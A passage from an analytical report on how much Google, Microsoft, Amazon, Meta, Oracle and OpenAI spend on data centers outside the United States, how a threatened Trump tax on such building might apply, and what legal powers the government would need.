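The Finnish project works out at about $1.9 billion a quarter, less than 4% of $51.4 billion. The comparison is rough, and the true share may be smaller, because the €13 billion may include partnerships and energy projects that Alphabet would not book as capital spending.

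Four of the five commitments in the table, those for Finland, India, Belgium and Germany, cover 2027. Together they average about $15 billion a year, or roughly 8% of what Alphabet expected in February to spend in 2026. At its recent pace, Alphabet spends the full amount committed to Finland in less than four weeks. The $15 billion average is not an estimate of the company's total spending abroad, because it leaves out smaller projects and sites that Google announced earlier or never announced with a price. Still, stopping the best-known foreign projects would free only a modest amount for building in the United States.

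The same sum is very large for Finland. The €3.6 billion a year that Google forecasts is more than 1% of the country's GDP, and the Loviisa contract supports a plant that produces a tenth of Finland's electricity.

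## What are Microsoft and Amazon building abroad?

Microsoft and Amazon run the world's two largest cloud businesses, and both were adding data centers abroad when Trump made his threat on 20 November, though he named neither company. Microsoft expected about $170 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Amazon about $220 billion, but these worldwide totals include American sites. The sums they have announced for individual countries are a poor guide to the foreign share, because they combine data centers with wages, warehouses and television productions.

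### Microsoft's 24 new data centers

Ehsan reported that Microsoft added 24 data centers across five continents in the three months to September 2026. The Chinese business outlet Yicai gave the same number in its report on the company's 28 October earnings call. Only Ehsan mentions the five continents, but this is plausible because Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July earnings call that it had added 31 data centers "across 5 continents" in the June quarter. It also reported adding 88 over the fiscal year, which, with the 24 from the September quarter, makes 112 in fifteen months.

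The count doesn't separate foreign data centers from domestic ones, or buildings that Microsoft owns from space it rents. One of the five continents is presumably North America, and most of the 24 could be there, with one or two on each of the others. A tax on new construction would also miss any data center that opened by September.

Microsoft is expanding at the pace it promised. In October 2025, it planned to roughly double its data-center footprint in two years, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. In July 2026, it said it was on track to double its capacity in that time and had added a gigawatt in one quarter.

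### What Microsoft owns and what it rents

Microsoft has lowered its 2026 spending forecast twice, the first time without reducing what it planned to build. It had told investors to expect $190 billion, including about $25 billion for higher component prices. In July it lowered the forecast to about $175 billion and said its plans were "unchanged" (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*).

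The difference came from rented buildings. Microsoft's capital spending includes finance leases, which resemble purchases, but not operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the building's useful life. Microsoft used to assume that a data center lasts 15 years, so a 15-year lease covered its whole life. From July it assumed 25 years, so the same lease now covers only 60% and will usually be an operating lease. This change removed about $15 billion of planned spending from the forecast, but Microsoft did not give up any sites.

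The second drop was smaller. On a call in October, chief financial officer Amy Hood forecast about $170 billion for the year, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, less than its forecast of at least $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*).

Microsoft does much of its expansion by leasing data centers, so its capital spending alone leaves out a good deal of that growth. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) put the value of the leases it had signed at about three-quarters of the company's forecast capital spending for the year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a lease spreads its cost over many years. No published breakdown by country shows how much of the $130 billion is foreign.

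Most of Microsoft's capital spending goes to machines rather than buildings. In the September quarter, it spent about three-quarters on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the remaining roughly $11 billion on longer-lived assets in the United States and abroad. Hood said in July that land and construction are a smaller part of the cost and that Microsoft can change the timing of much of that work. It can also stagger chip installation. Microsoft could therefore respond to a tax by finishing a foreign building and filling it slowly, which outsiders would have trouble noticing.

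### Microsoft's largest commitments of 2025

Microsoft announced the four commitments below, which are among its largest, between September and December 2025. The last column gives the stage of each as the companies described it at the time.

| Country | Amount and period | Running costs | Builder or partner | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $30 billion, 2025–2028 | About half | Microsoft; Nscale for a supercomputer at Loughton | Existing cloud sites; Loughton due in early 2027 |
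| India | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029 | Included, share not given | Microsoft | Existing cloud sites; Hyderabad region due in mid-2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | $15.2 billion, 2023–2029 | About $3.6 billion | Microsoft; G42 and its subsidiary Khazna | Nearly half spent by the end of 2025 |
| Portugal | $10 billion over several years | Unclear | Start Campus and Nscale, at Sines | First chips due in early 2026 |

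The British plan is the largest. Microsoft presented it in September 2025, just before Trump's state visit, when the two governments were promoting a technology partnership. About $15 billion of it is for cloud and AI infrastructure, and a similar amount is for Microsoft's other operations in the country. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, is to supply the Loughton supercomputer, which will have more than 23,000 Nvidia chips.

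In Portugal, Microsoft is mainly a customer. Start Campus develops the site at Sines, on the Atlantic coast, and Nscale was to install 12,600 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft to use. A tax on companies that "build" abroad, in Trump's word, might not apply to Microsoft at Sines, even though its money makes the project possible.

Microsoft has given the most detail about its spending in the United Arab Emirates. It expected to spend $7.3 billion there from 2023 through 2025: $1.5 billion on a stake in the Emirati AI company G42, more than $4.6 billion on data centers, and $1.2 billion on local running costs. From 2026 to 2029, it planned to spend another $5.5 billion on data centers and $2.4 billion on running costs. In November 2025, it announced 200 megawatts of new capacity through Khazna, which would start coming online before the end of 2026.

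### Amazon's plan for Germany

Amazon's newest large commitment is more than €16 billion in Germany, for the whole company, according to its release of 20 October, APA-OTS's *Invest in Germany Summit* (2026). Deutscher gave a higher figure, writing that Amazon Web Services (AWS) planned to invest €18 billion there in 2027. *AWS Bets $18B On Germany AI Data Center Boom Amid Public Backlash* (Haranas, 2026) gives $18 billion, and €16 billion is a little over that at the exchange rate Google used for Finland. The €18 billion figure is therefore probably the dollar amount with the wrong currency sign.

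Amazon plans to spend €4.8 billion (about $5.5 billion), or 30% of the total, on its AWS cloud region in Frankfurt. The rest includes satellite internet, logistics projects and German productions for Prime Video, its streaming service. The larger mistake is therefore to report the whole $18 billion as data-center spending, which overstates the Frankfurt share more than threefold.

Even so, €4.8 billion in one year is a clear increase. Amazon's fact sheet on AWS in Germany lists €9.6 billion for the Frankfurt region from 2014 to 2023 and a further €8.8 billion for 2024 to 2026, which is less than €3 billion a year. Amazon said in its 2024 announcement that the €8.8 billion would "build, maintain, and operate" the region, so it includes running costs. The 2027 money is for "expansion". If that excludes running costs, the rise in construction spending is steeper than the two figures suggest.

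In January 2026, AWS opened a separate German project, its European Sovereign Cloud, in the eastern state of Brandenburg. Amazon plans to invest up to €7.8 billion in it through 2040, according to *Amazon Putting Billions in German Cloud Centers*, an article by Germany's foreign-trade agency, GTAI. That averages about half a billion euros a year, a tenth of what Amazon intends to spend in Frankfurt in 2027.

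Amazon has more than 40,000 permanent employees in Germany, and 3,000 of them work for AWS, including sales and development staff. Most of Amazon's German jobs involve delivering parcels to customers there, so they couldn't move to the United States even if Trump wanted them to.

### Amazon's other large commitments

Most of Amazon's other country announcements date from 2025. Where the company gave both a total and a data-center figure, the table shows both.

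| Country | Announced total | Data-center part | Running costs in the data-center part | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | More than €16 billion, 2027 | €4.8 billion for Frankfurt | Unclear | Expansion of a region open since 2014 |
| India | $35 billion by 2030 | $12.7 billion by 2030, under a 2023 plan | Unclear | Expansion in Mumbai and Hyderabad |
| United Kingdom | £40 billion, 2025–2027 | £8 billion, 2024–2028 | Included | Expansion of existing sites |
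| Australia | A$20 billion, 2025–2029 | All of it | Included | Expansion in Sydney and Melbourne |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $10 billion in two plans | All or nearly all | Unclear | New region due in 2026 |

The Saudi entry combines two projects. In 2024, AWS said it would invest more than $5.3 billion in a cloud region of its own. In May 2025, during Trump's trip to the Gulf, AWS and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in the kingdom. Because Humain is state-owned, the second project is closer to a government agreement than to an ordinary cloud expansion.

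Amazon owns some of its data centers and leases others. Its country totals usually combine the two, so they don't show how much a tax on owned buildings would cover.

### Why the headline sums cannot be added

Microsoft's four commitments total $72.7 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of how much the company is building. In Britain and the Emirates, where Microsoft gave details, only about $26 billion of the roughly $45 billion announced is capital spending on infrastructure. The rest is salaries, other running costs and the stake in G42.

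Amazon's investment totals include warehouses as well as data centers, and most of the £40 billion for Britain is not for computing. That figure also includes most of the £8 billion for data centers that Amazon had already announced in 2024, so adding the two would double-count that money. Similarly, the fact sheet's total of €18.4 billion for Frankfurt includes the €8.8 billion announced in 2024.

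Some commitments include money already spent. In December 2025 Microsoft announced C$19 billion for Canada, covering 2023 to 2027. It planned to spend a little more than C$7.5 billion of that over the next two years, so it had already spent most of the total.

When Nscale buys chips for Loughton or Sines and rents them to Microsoft, Nscale reports an investment and Microsoft reports a commitment to pay for the same chips. Taxing both companies would cost more than the chips seem to justify, while taxing only American owners might collect nothing.

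By a rough estimate, Microsoft's planned spending in Britain, the Emirates and India averages less than $10 billion a year, or under 6% of the $170 billion the company expected to spend in 2026. The infrastructure part of the British plan averages about $4 billion a year, and the remaining data-center spending in the Emirates about $1.4 billion. India adds $4.4 billion if the whole sum is counted as capital spending, although not all of it is. The estimate leaves out Portugal because the spending there has no fixed period.

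The data-center portions of Amazon's plans for Germany, India, Britain and Australia together average about $12 billion a year, or about 5% of the $220 billion. The comparison is rough because the German figure covers only 2027 and some of the money is for running costs. As with Google's figure, neither percentage is an estimate of total spending abroad.

### How much lies outside the United States

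Microsoft's annual reports come closer to an answer. They divide long-lived assets between the United States and other countries, and in the report for the fiscal year to June 2023, about 39% were outside the United States. The figure is dated, and it counts each asset in the country of the subsidiary that controls it, which may not be where the building is. It also includes goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business, which is unrelated to servers. Still, a foreign share anywhere near 39% would be several times what the country announcements suggest, and the figure suggests that Microsoft already had a lot abroad before most of the AI building began.

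Amazon's annual report divides property and equipment by business segment, and AWS is a single worldwide segment, so the breakdown shows how much Amazon has invested in its cloud business but not how much of that is abroad. The $220 billion doesn't show this either, because it also covers warehouses and satellites.

If Trump taxed only new foreign projects, the announced commitments would be a reasonable starting point for an estimate. If he also taxed existing sites, the estimate would have to cover all of the companies' foreign data centers. Microsoft publishes only a crude figure for these, and Amazon's segment table can't be used to estimate them.

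### What ties the companies to these sites

Customers outside the United States brought in 49% of Microsoft's revenue in the fiscal year ending June 2025. Some of the largest are public bodies. Microsoft said in July 2026 that NHS England, which runs England's health service, was rolling out the company's Copilot assistant to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Data residency requirements can mean that such a customer's work has to be handled in a local data center.

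At the end of September, Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue that it had not yet recorded, according to its *FY27 Q1* results release. This revenue is for services Microsoft has promised to deliver, and the release doesn't break it down by country. In July, Microsoft put the average duration of these contracts at 2.3 years, much shorter than the life of a building. It could therefore leave some markets gradually by not renewing contracts, though it would lose a lot of business.

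Other contracts hardly tie Microsoft to any country. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity. Microsoft could host an AI developer's training runs in Texas if it had room there, but Hood said in July that demand still exceeded supply, so moving foreign work to the United States would make customers wait longer.

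**Sovereign clouds.** European customers fear that the US government could order an American provider to cut them off or hand over their data, and Trump's threat can only increase that fear. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to increase its European data-center capacity by 40% within two years. It also promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would write that promise into its contracts with European governments.

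Microsoft's promise to sue probably wouldn't cover a tax on new buildings, because a tax is not an order to suspend services. The tax would make its promise of 40% more capacity more expensive to keep. Microsoft told investors in July that AI sovereignty was "increasingly top of mind" for its customers and that it would offer models from the French company Mistral on its Sovereign Cloud. Some versions of the Sovereign Cloud run on equipment the customer controls, with no connection to Microsoft. If taxes made its own European data centers too expensive, Microsoft could sell more of these versions.

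Amazon went further and built a separate cloud. On its page about AWS's commitment to Germany, Amazon describes the Brandenburg site as a service for public bodies and highly regulated industries with strict requirements for data residency and operational autonomy. EU residents run it through German companies, and Amazon designed it to keep working if it is cut off from the rest of AWS. But Amazon still owns it, so the design protects customers much better from a severed connection than from a tax on the American parent, which would have to absorb the cost or pass it on.

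The Gulf projects depend on agreements with governments as well as on customers. Microsoft bought its stake in G42 in 2024 under an agreement that gave assurances to the US and Emirati governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Withdrawing would upset a partner that the US government helped choose.

Amazon's commitment to build in Germany is political rather than contractual. The company announced its 2027 plan at the German government's investment summit in Berlin, where Economy Minister Katherina Reiche called it a clear vote of confidence in the country. Dropping the plan would embarrass both Amazon and the government, but such an announcement doesn't usually give a government the right to make a company build.

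### Plans that changed before the threat

Both companies had revised foreign projects well before Trump spoke. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned planned projects in the United States and Europe that would have used two gigawatts of electricity. They blamed an oversupply of computing power relative to Microsoft's forecasts. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped or delayed work in Indonesia, Britain, Australia and three American states. Microsoft answered that it plans capacity years ahead and adjusts as needs change. But five months later, it announced the $30 billion for Britain.

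Amazon also slowed down that spring. Wells Fargo analysts wrote that AWS had paused some talks about leasing data-center space, especially abroad. Amazon called this routine capacity management.

The most serious damage came in March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, when drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power failures, and further damage from the water used to fight the fires. It advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

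The attack is better evidence for keeping important sites at home than anything Trump cited on 20 November. But it has little to do with China, and a data center in Frankfurt doesn't face the same danger. The attack also strengthens the case for backup regions abroad.

Landlords and other suppliers caused the most recent setback. Microsoft's cloud business grew faster than analysts expected in the September quarter despite delays from some third-party providers, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Hood said that some of this capacity would now arrive in the second half of the fiscal year, from January to June 2027, 钛媒体 reported. She was speaking of Microsoft's capacity as a whole, so it is unclear whether the delays affected foreign sites. She also expected capital spending to speed up in those months, partly because of the late deliveries,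 so a jump in early 2027 would be weak evidence of how Microsoft had responded to Trump.

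## What do Meta, Oracle and OpenAI have abroad?

Meta, Oracle and OpenAI are exposed to the threat differently because some own more than others. Meta owns several large data centers abroad and uses them for its own apps. Oracle sells cloud services in more than 20 countries, but it usually owns the computers and rents the building. OpenAI mostly sponsors sites that other companies build, and rents computing power there or plans to. By 20 November 2026, it had paused one of its four best-documented foreign projects, and Microsoft had replaced it in another.

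### Meta's own buildings

Meta opened its first data center outside the United States in 2013, in Luleå in northern Sweden, where cold air helps cool the servers and hydropower is plentiful. It opened one at Clonee, near Dublin, in 2018 and another in Odense, Denmark, in 2019. In 2018 it also announced an 11-story data center in Singapore, at a cost of about $1 billion. Meta designed it to be tall because the city has little land.

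These sites mainly serve Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Unlike Microsoft, Meta has few customers such as hospitals and banks whose contracts tie it to a particular country, so in principle it could serve more of its foreign users from the United States, though pages would load a little more slowly. Privacy law is a bigger obstacle. In May 2023 the Irish data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to the United States. A new agreement between the EU and the US made such transfers lawful again two months later, but courts had struck down two earlier ones. Meta therefore has a reason to keep machines in Europe even when it doesn't strictly need them there.

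All four sites were running well before the threat, so a tax on new construction would not affect them unless Meta expanded them. Meta would bear the full cost of a tax on existing sites, because it owns both the buildings and the servers and has no landlord or local partner to share it.

Meta has also dropped European plans without pressure from Washington. In 2022 it gave up a very large site at Zeewolde, in the Netherlands, after Dutch politicians and residents objected. Later that year it canceled two more buildings in Odense because it was redesigning its data centers for AI.

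### Meta's rented site in India

In June 2026, Meta agreed to lease a data center in Jamnagar, Gujarat, India, from the conglomerate Reliance Industries. Meta (2026) described the data center as its first AI-enabled one in India. It will have a capacity of 168 megawatts, with an option to expand, and Meta will pay for all the energy and water it uses.

Reliance does nearly everything else. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) lists design, construction, utilities, renewable power and network connections among the company's tasks, and says it will deliver the data center within two years, which means by June 2028. When Trump made his threat, the data center that Reliance, an Indian company, had agreed to build for Meta did not yet exist.

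Meta isn't building anything at Jamnagar if "build" means construction, but Reliance is designing the facility for Meta, an arrangement known in real estate as built to suit, and probably would not have started it without Meta's order. Reliance is also developing one of the world's largest data-center campuses around the facility, so if a tax drove Meta away, Reliance might find another tenant and no construction would move to the United States.

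Besides the lease, Meta has contracted for 925 megawatts of new wind and solar power in several Indian states, and it is laying an undersea cable, Project Waterworth, that will improve India's connections. In 2020 it invested $5.7 billion in Jio Platforms, Reliance's telecom and digital business. None of these is a data center, but a broad tax could count the power contracts and the cable, which make Meta's data centers more useful.

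### Oracle's machines in other companies' buildings

Oracle told investors in 2025 that the vast majority of its capital spending goes to equipment and that it covers land, buildings and power through leases. It also puts its hardware in the data centers of its rivals Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so their cloud customers can run Oracle's database on Oracle machines in the same building as the rest of their software. Oracle's Alloy product lets local companies, such as Fujitsu in Japan, run Oracle's cloud and sell it under their own names.

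A tax on building owners would therefore miss most of Oracle's foreign capacity, while a tax on servers would cover much more of it. In a Microsoft data center that also houses Oracle's machines, the government would have two American companies to charge and would have to decide which of them had built the site.

The table shows Oracle's largest country commitments from 2024 and 2025. They cover cloud and AI services in general, so some of the money may go to staff and other running costs.

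| Country | Amount and period | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $14 billion over ten years | May 2025 |
| Japan | More than $8 billion over ten years | April 2024 |
| Malaysia | More than $6.5 billion, no period given | October 2024 |
| United Kingdom | $5 billion over five years | March 2025 |
| Germany | $2 billion over five years | July 2025 |
| Netherlands | $1 billion over five years | July 2025 |

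Without Malaysia, these plans average about $3.8 billion a year. In December 2025 Oracle expected capital spending of about $50 billion for the fiscal year to May 2026, so the five countries would account for less than 8% of it. That share is close to those for the named foreign projects of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and it has the same gaps.

Oracle made its Saudi commitment around the time of Trump's visit to the kingdom, and Safra Catz, then its chief executive, publicly credited his administration's leadership for the investment. A tax that covered the project would penalize that investment.

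### Oracle's debt

Oracle could absorb a tax less easily than the larger cloud companies because it is borrowing heavily to expand. In the year to November 2025, its capital spending exceeded the cash generated by its operations by about $13 billion. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half through debt and the rest through shares and similar securities. It had also signed $248 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun. Most run for 15 to 19 years.

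Foreign sites are not the main cause of this borrowing. Oracle's largest known customer contract, with OpenAI, is for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. But Oracle would have to pay a foreign data-center tax out of cash it already needs for American construction and interest payments. Leaving a country would not save much at first, because a tenant with a long lease must keep paying rent after switching off its servers.

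If Oracle slows its foreign expansion in 2027, its debts will be at least as plausible a cause as Trump's remarks.

### OpenAI's Stargate projects

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan for very large AI data centers in the United States. It soon began using the name for projects abroad through its OpenAI for Countries program, and aimed for ten partnerships in the program's first phase. By September 2025, OpenAI had almost 7 gigawatts planned in the United States.

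The foreign announcements often use the word "offtake", a term from the energy business. An offtaker is a customer that agrees in advance to buy some of what a plant will produce. A builder can borrow from a bank against a signed offtake contract. A customer that has only expressed interest is much less useful to the builder, and OpenAI had publicly done only that in two of the four countries below.

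| Country | Owner or developer | Operator | Chips | Planned capacity | Running on 20 November 2026 | What OpenAI had promised to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | G42, through Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia | 1,000 MW, starting with 200 MW | Apparently none | No amount published |
| Norway | Nscale, at first with Aker | Nscale | Nvidia | 230 MW, with hopes for 290 MW more | None for OpenAI | Nothing; talks ended without a contract |
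| United Kingdom | Nscale | Nscale | Nvidia | 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later | None known; project paused | Nothing; it would "explore" a purchase |
| India | Tata Consultancy Services, through HyperVault | Presumably HyperVault | Not named | 100 MW, perhaps 1,000 MW later | None known | A multi-year agreement; no price published |

Excluding Norway and the UK, OpenAI's firmest foreign plans total 1,100 megawatts, of which 1,000 are in Abu Dhabi. The total is less than a sixth of what OpenAI had planned in the United States.

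### Who builds Stargate UAE?

Stargate UAE is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that Trump and the Emirati president, Mohammed bin Zayed, announced in May 2025. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanked Trump for making its agreement possible and said the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population.

Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub* names six partners in the project: G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*, G42 constructs the data center, OpenAI and Oracle operate it together, Nvidia supplies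 the computing systems, and Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, provides security and connections. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, helped found Stargate in the United States.

Microsoft owns a stake in G42, the company building the cluster, but is not a partner in the project.

Trump threatened companies that "build data centers in other countries", in the words Mollman quoted. Taken literally, the builder in Abu Dhabi is Khazna, an Emirati company, so a US tax on builders would collect nothing there. But people often say that a company is building something when it starts the project and another company does the construction. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) used the word this way when it wrote that OpenAI and its partners would build the cluster.

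The partners have not published a full account of who pays for what, so the funding does not settle the question. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, put the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion. A source told Axios in 2025 that new Emirati spending in the Gulf through G42 could total $8 billion to $10 billion. If both figures are roughly right, others would have to pay about two-thirds of the cost. The estimates date from different stages of the project and may not cover the same things, so the gap could be smaller.

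How much the American companies will own in Abu Dhabi depends largely on who buys the chips and other computing equipment. If Oracle does, as it usually does elsewhere, it will have a large investment on the site and OpenAI may have almost none. If G42 does, the American companies may own very little there and mainly run machines for a fee. OpenAI's announcement does not include the amount of computing power it will rent, the price or the length of the rental.

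A tax on operators would reach OpenAI and Oracle, but the government would have to divide the tax between them. It would also tax companies for running a data center, which is not quite what Trump said. His remark about companies that "try and do it" could cover all the American partners, including Nvidia and Cisco, but it is too vague to identify any one of them as the builder.

Trump's reasons for the threat also apply poorly to Stargate UAE. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to The Straits Times, so the deal already contains a safeguard against the danger he described. The UAE also promised to invest in Stargate's American sites, and Axios reported that it would put a dollar into American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on the Abu Dhabi project. Stopping Stargate UAE could therefore deprive the United States of some of the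 construction Trump wants to attract.

The worry about foreign control does apply here, because a company close to the Emirati government owns the building. In a dispute, the Americans could cut off their software and support, but they could not move the building to the United States.

### Delays and the war with Iran

Stargate UAE was behind schedule before Trump spoke. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in five phases over three years. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) gave the date for the first 200 megawatts, but the work was unfinished when that quarter ended on 30 September. Khazna announced only in early December that it had completed the two buildings for this phase and was starting to commission them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Commissioning means testing the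 power, cooling and other systems before normal use, so the site was presumably not serving customers on 20 November.

The larger change came from the war with Iran. In March, Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

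On 11 September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. Its six sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defenses and blast-resistant concrete. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

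The first gigawatt seemed fairly safe. An industry executive and another person with knowledge of the plans expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection and the later phases to go to the other locations. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that it was keeping the details under review. OpenAI reported good progress. Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco did not respond.

All of this happened at least ten weeks before Trump's tax threat. If the campus ends up smaller, later or more scattered than planned in 2025, the war is the first explanation to consider. The attacks also gave American companies a reason to hesitate about building in the Gulf, and a tax exemption would not remove it.

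### Norway: Microsoft takes OpenAI's place

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a data center at Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, as the company's first in Europe. Nscale, the British company that also supplies chips to Microsoft at Loughton and Sines, was to design and build it. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker each expected to own half. They chose Narvik for its cheap hydropower and cool climate and hoped to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

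OpenAI wrote that it welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", but it did not commit to becoming one. Quartz (2026) reported, citing a source who spoke to CNBC, that OpenAI wanted about half of the site's 230 megawatts. OpenAI never reached an agreement with Nscale.

On 15 April 2026 Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik. Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The new rental starts in 2027 (ITPro, *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). By the time of the announcement, Nscale had become the project's sole manager after a consolidation of its joint venture with Aker (ICTbusiness, *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway*).

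Narvik shows why announcements are an unreliable way to count American data centers abroad. OpenAI's name was on a site that it neither owned nor had agreed to use, while Microsoft became a much larger customer there without constructing the building. A tax on tenants would have to be based on the contracts, because relying on the Stargate name would mean taxing the wrong company.

### The UK: a pause over energy and regulation

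Stargate UK was more tentative from the start. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (16 September 2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. It wanted the chips for work where location matters legally, such as public services, finance and national security. Nscale was to provide the capacity at several sites, including Cobalt Park in northeast England.

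OpenAI gave no figure in megawatts for Stargate UK, but one can be estimated from Nscale's plan to house 23,040 similar chips in 50 megawatts at Loughton, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 8,000 chips would need about 17 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 67. Even at its largest, Stargate UK would have been well under half the size of Meta's site in India.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, six days before Microsoft's Norwegian deal. It said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI's regulatory concerns were particularly about copyright, which affects what material a company may use to train its models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in its spending plans before an expected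 stock-market listing. These explanations are compatible, because a company that needs to save money has good reason to cut projects first in a country where industrial electricity is unusually expensive, especially if it hasn't signed a contract there.

The project may not have got far. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, relayed a report that OpenAI had apparently not inspected a key site before the announcement. The Guardian had earlier found a scaffolding yard and no sign of construction at the planned site of a supercomputer. That site may well have been Loughton, which Nscale describes as a separate project for Microsoft, so the scaffolding yard is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans. A search of news from August 2026 onward found no sign that Stargate UK had restarted.

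### India and the early agreements elsewhere

On 18 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would use data-center capacity in India as the first customer of HyperVault, the data-center business of the Indian technology company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). It would start with 100 megawatts and might grow to a gigawatt. TCS develops the site under a multi-year agreement, according to its statement in Deccan Chronicle's *TCS Partners OpenAI To Build 100MW AI Infrastructure*. Neither company published a price or named a chip supplier.

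The purpose is mostly to serve users in India. OpenAI had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there by then, and it wanted to offer its best models to government bodies and other customers that need to keep their data in the country.

In September HyperVault secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt. The company and its partners expect to invest up to 700 billion rupees, or very roughly $8 billion, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). The maximum size matches that in OpenAI's announcement, but the company did not name OpenAI as a tenant. HyperVault plans to build in phases as customers ask for capacity, and it wants to attract both hyperscalers and AI developers. If OpenAI took less than it had suggested, HyperVault could build more slowly or rent to other customers.

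OpenAI also signed early agreements in other countries in late 2025. In Argentina, it signed a letter of intent with the energy company Sur Energy for a project of up to 500 megawatts, at an announced cost of up to $25 billion. In South Korea, it agreed with Samsung and SK to explore new data centers. In Australia, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the data-center company NextDC about a large site in Sydney. At that stage, partners were to develop the Argentine and Australian sites.

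OpenAI could withdraw from a letter of intent at little cost, and it readily gave up projects in Norway and the UK that it had not yet contracted for. If one of these plans lapses in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the tax threat, OpenAI's need to save money, or a partner's failure to find financing.

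## What legal power could the government use?

Without Congress, Trump has a better legal case for banning American companies' foreign data centers than for taxing them. On 20 November, however, he said that companies could build abroad but would have to pay. Only Congress can create a federal tax. A president can forbid some foreign transactions by declaring an emergency, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for tariffs does not let him impose them. He can also make building abroad more expensive through chip tariffs, federal contracts and private deals.

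Searches up to early December found no analysis of the threat by tax or trade lawyers. This section's account of how these laws would apply to it is therefore an inference from their text and earlier cases.

### A tax needs Congress

The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress and requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court case about Trump's emergency tariffs, the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. The Court treated tariffs as a kind of tax, so he could hardly claim a power of his own to tax data centers. The Treasury Department can interpret existing tax laws but cannot create a new tax. The tax code gives the president one power to raise rates. A 1934 provision lets him double them for citizens and companies of a country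 that discriminates against American taxpayers. No president has used it, and it does not cover American companies.

Republicans have little time to pass a tax bill. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, about six weeks after the threat. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, although a procedure called budget reconciliation lets a simple majority change taxes. Republicans used it for the 2017 tax law, which took seven weeks from introduction to signature after months of preparation. Searches found no bill to tax foreign data centers.

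From January, Trump would need Democratic votes to pass his tax. Democrats won partly because voters were angry about data centers near their homes, so they have little reason to help him bring more to the United States. Some might still accept the tax as part of a deal that also taxed data centers in the United States.

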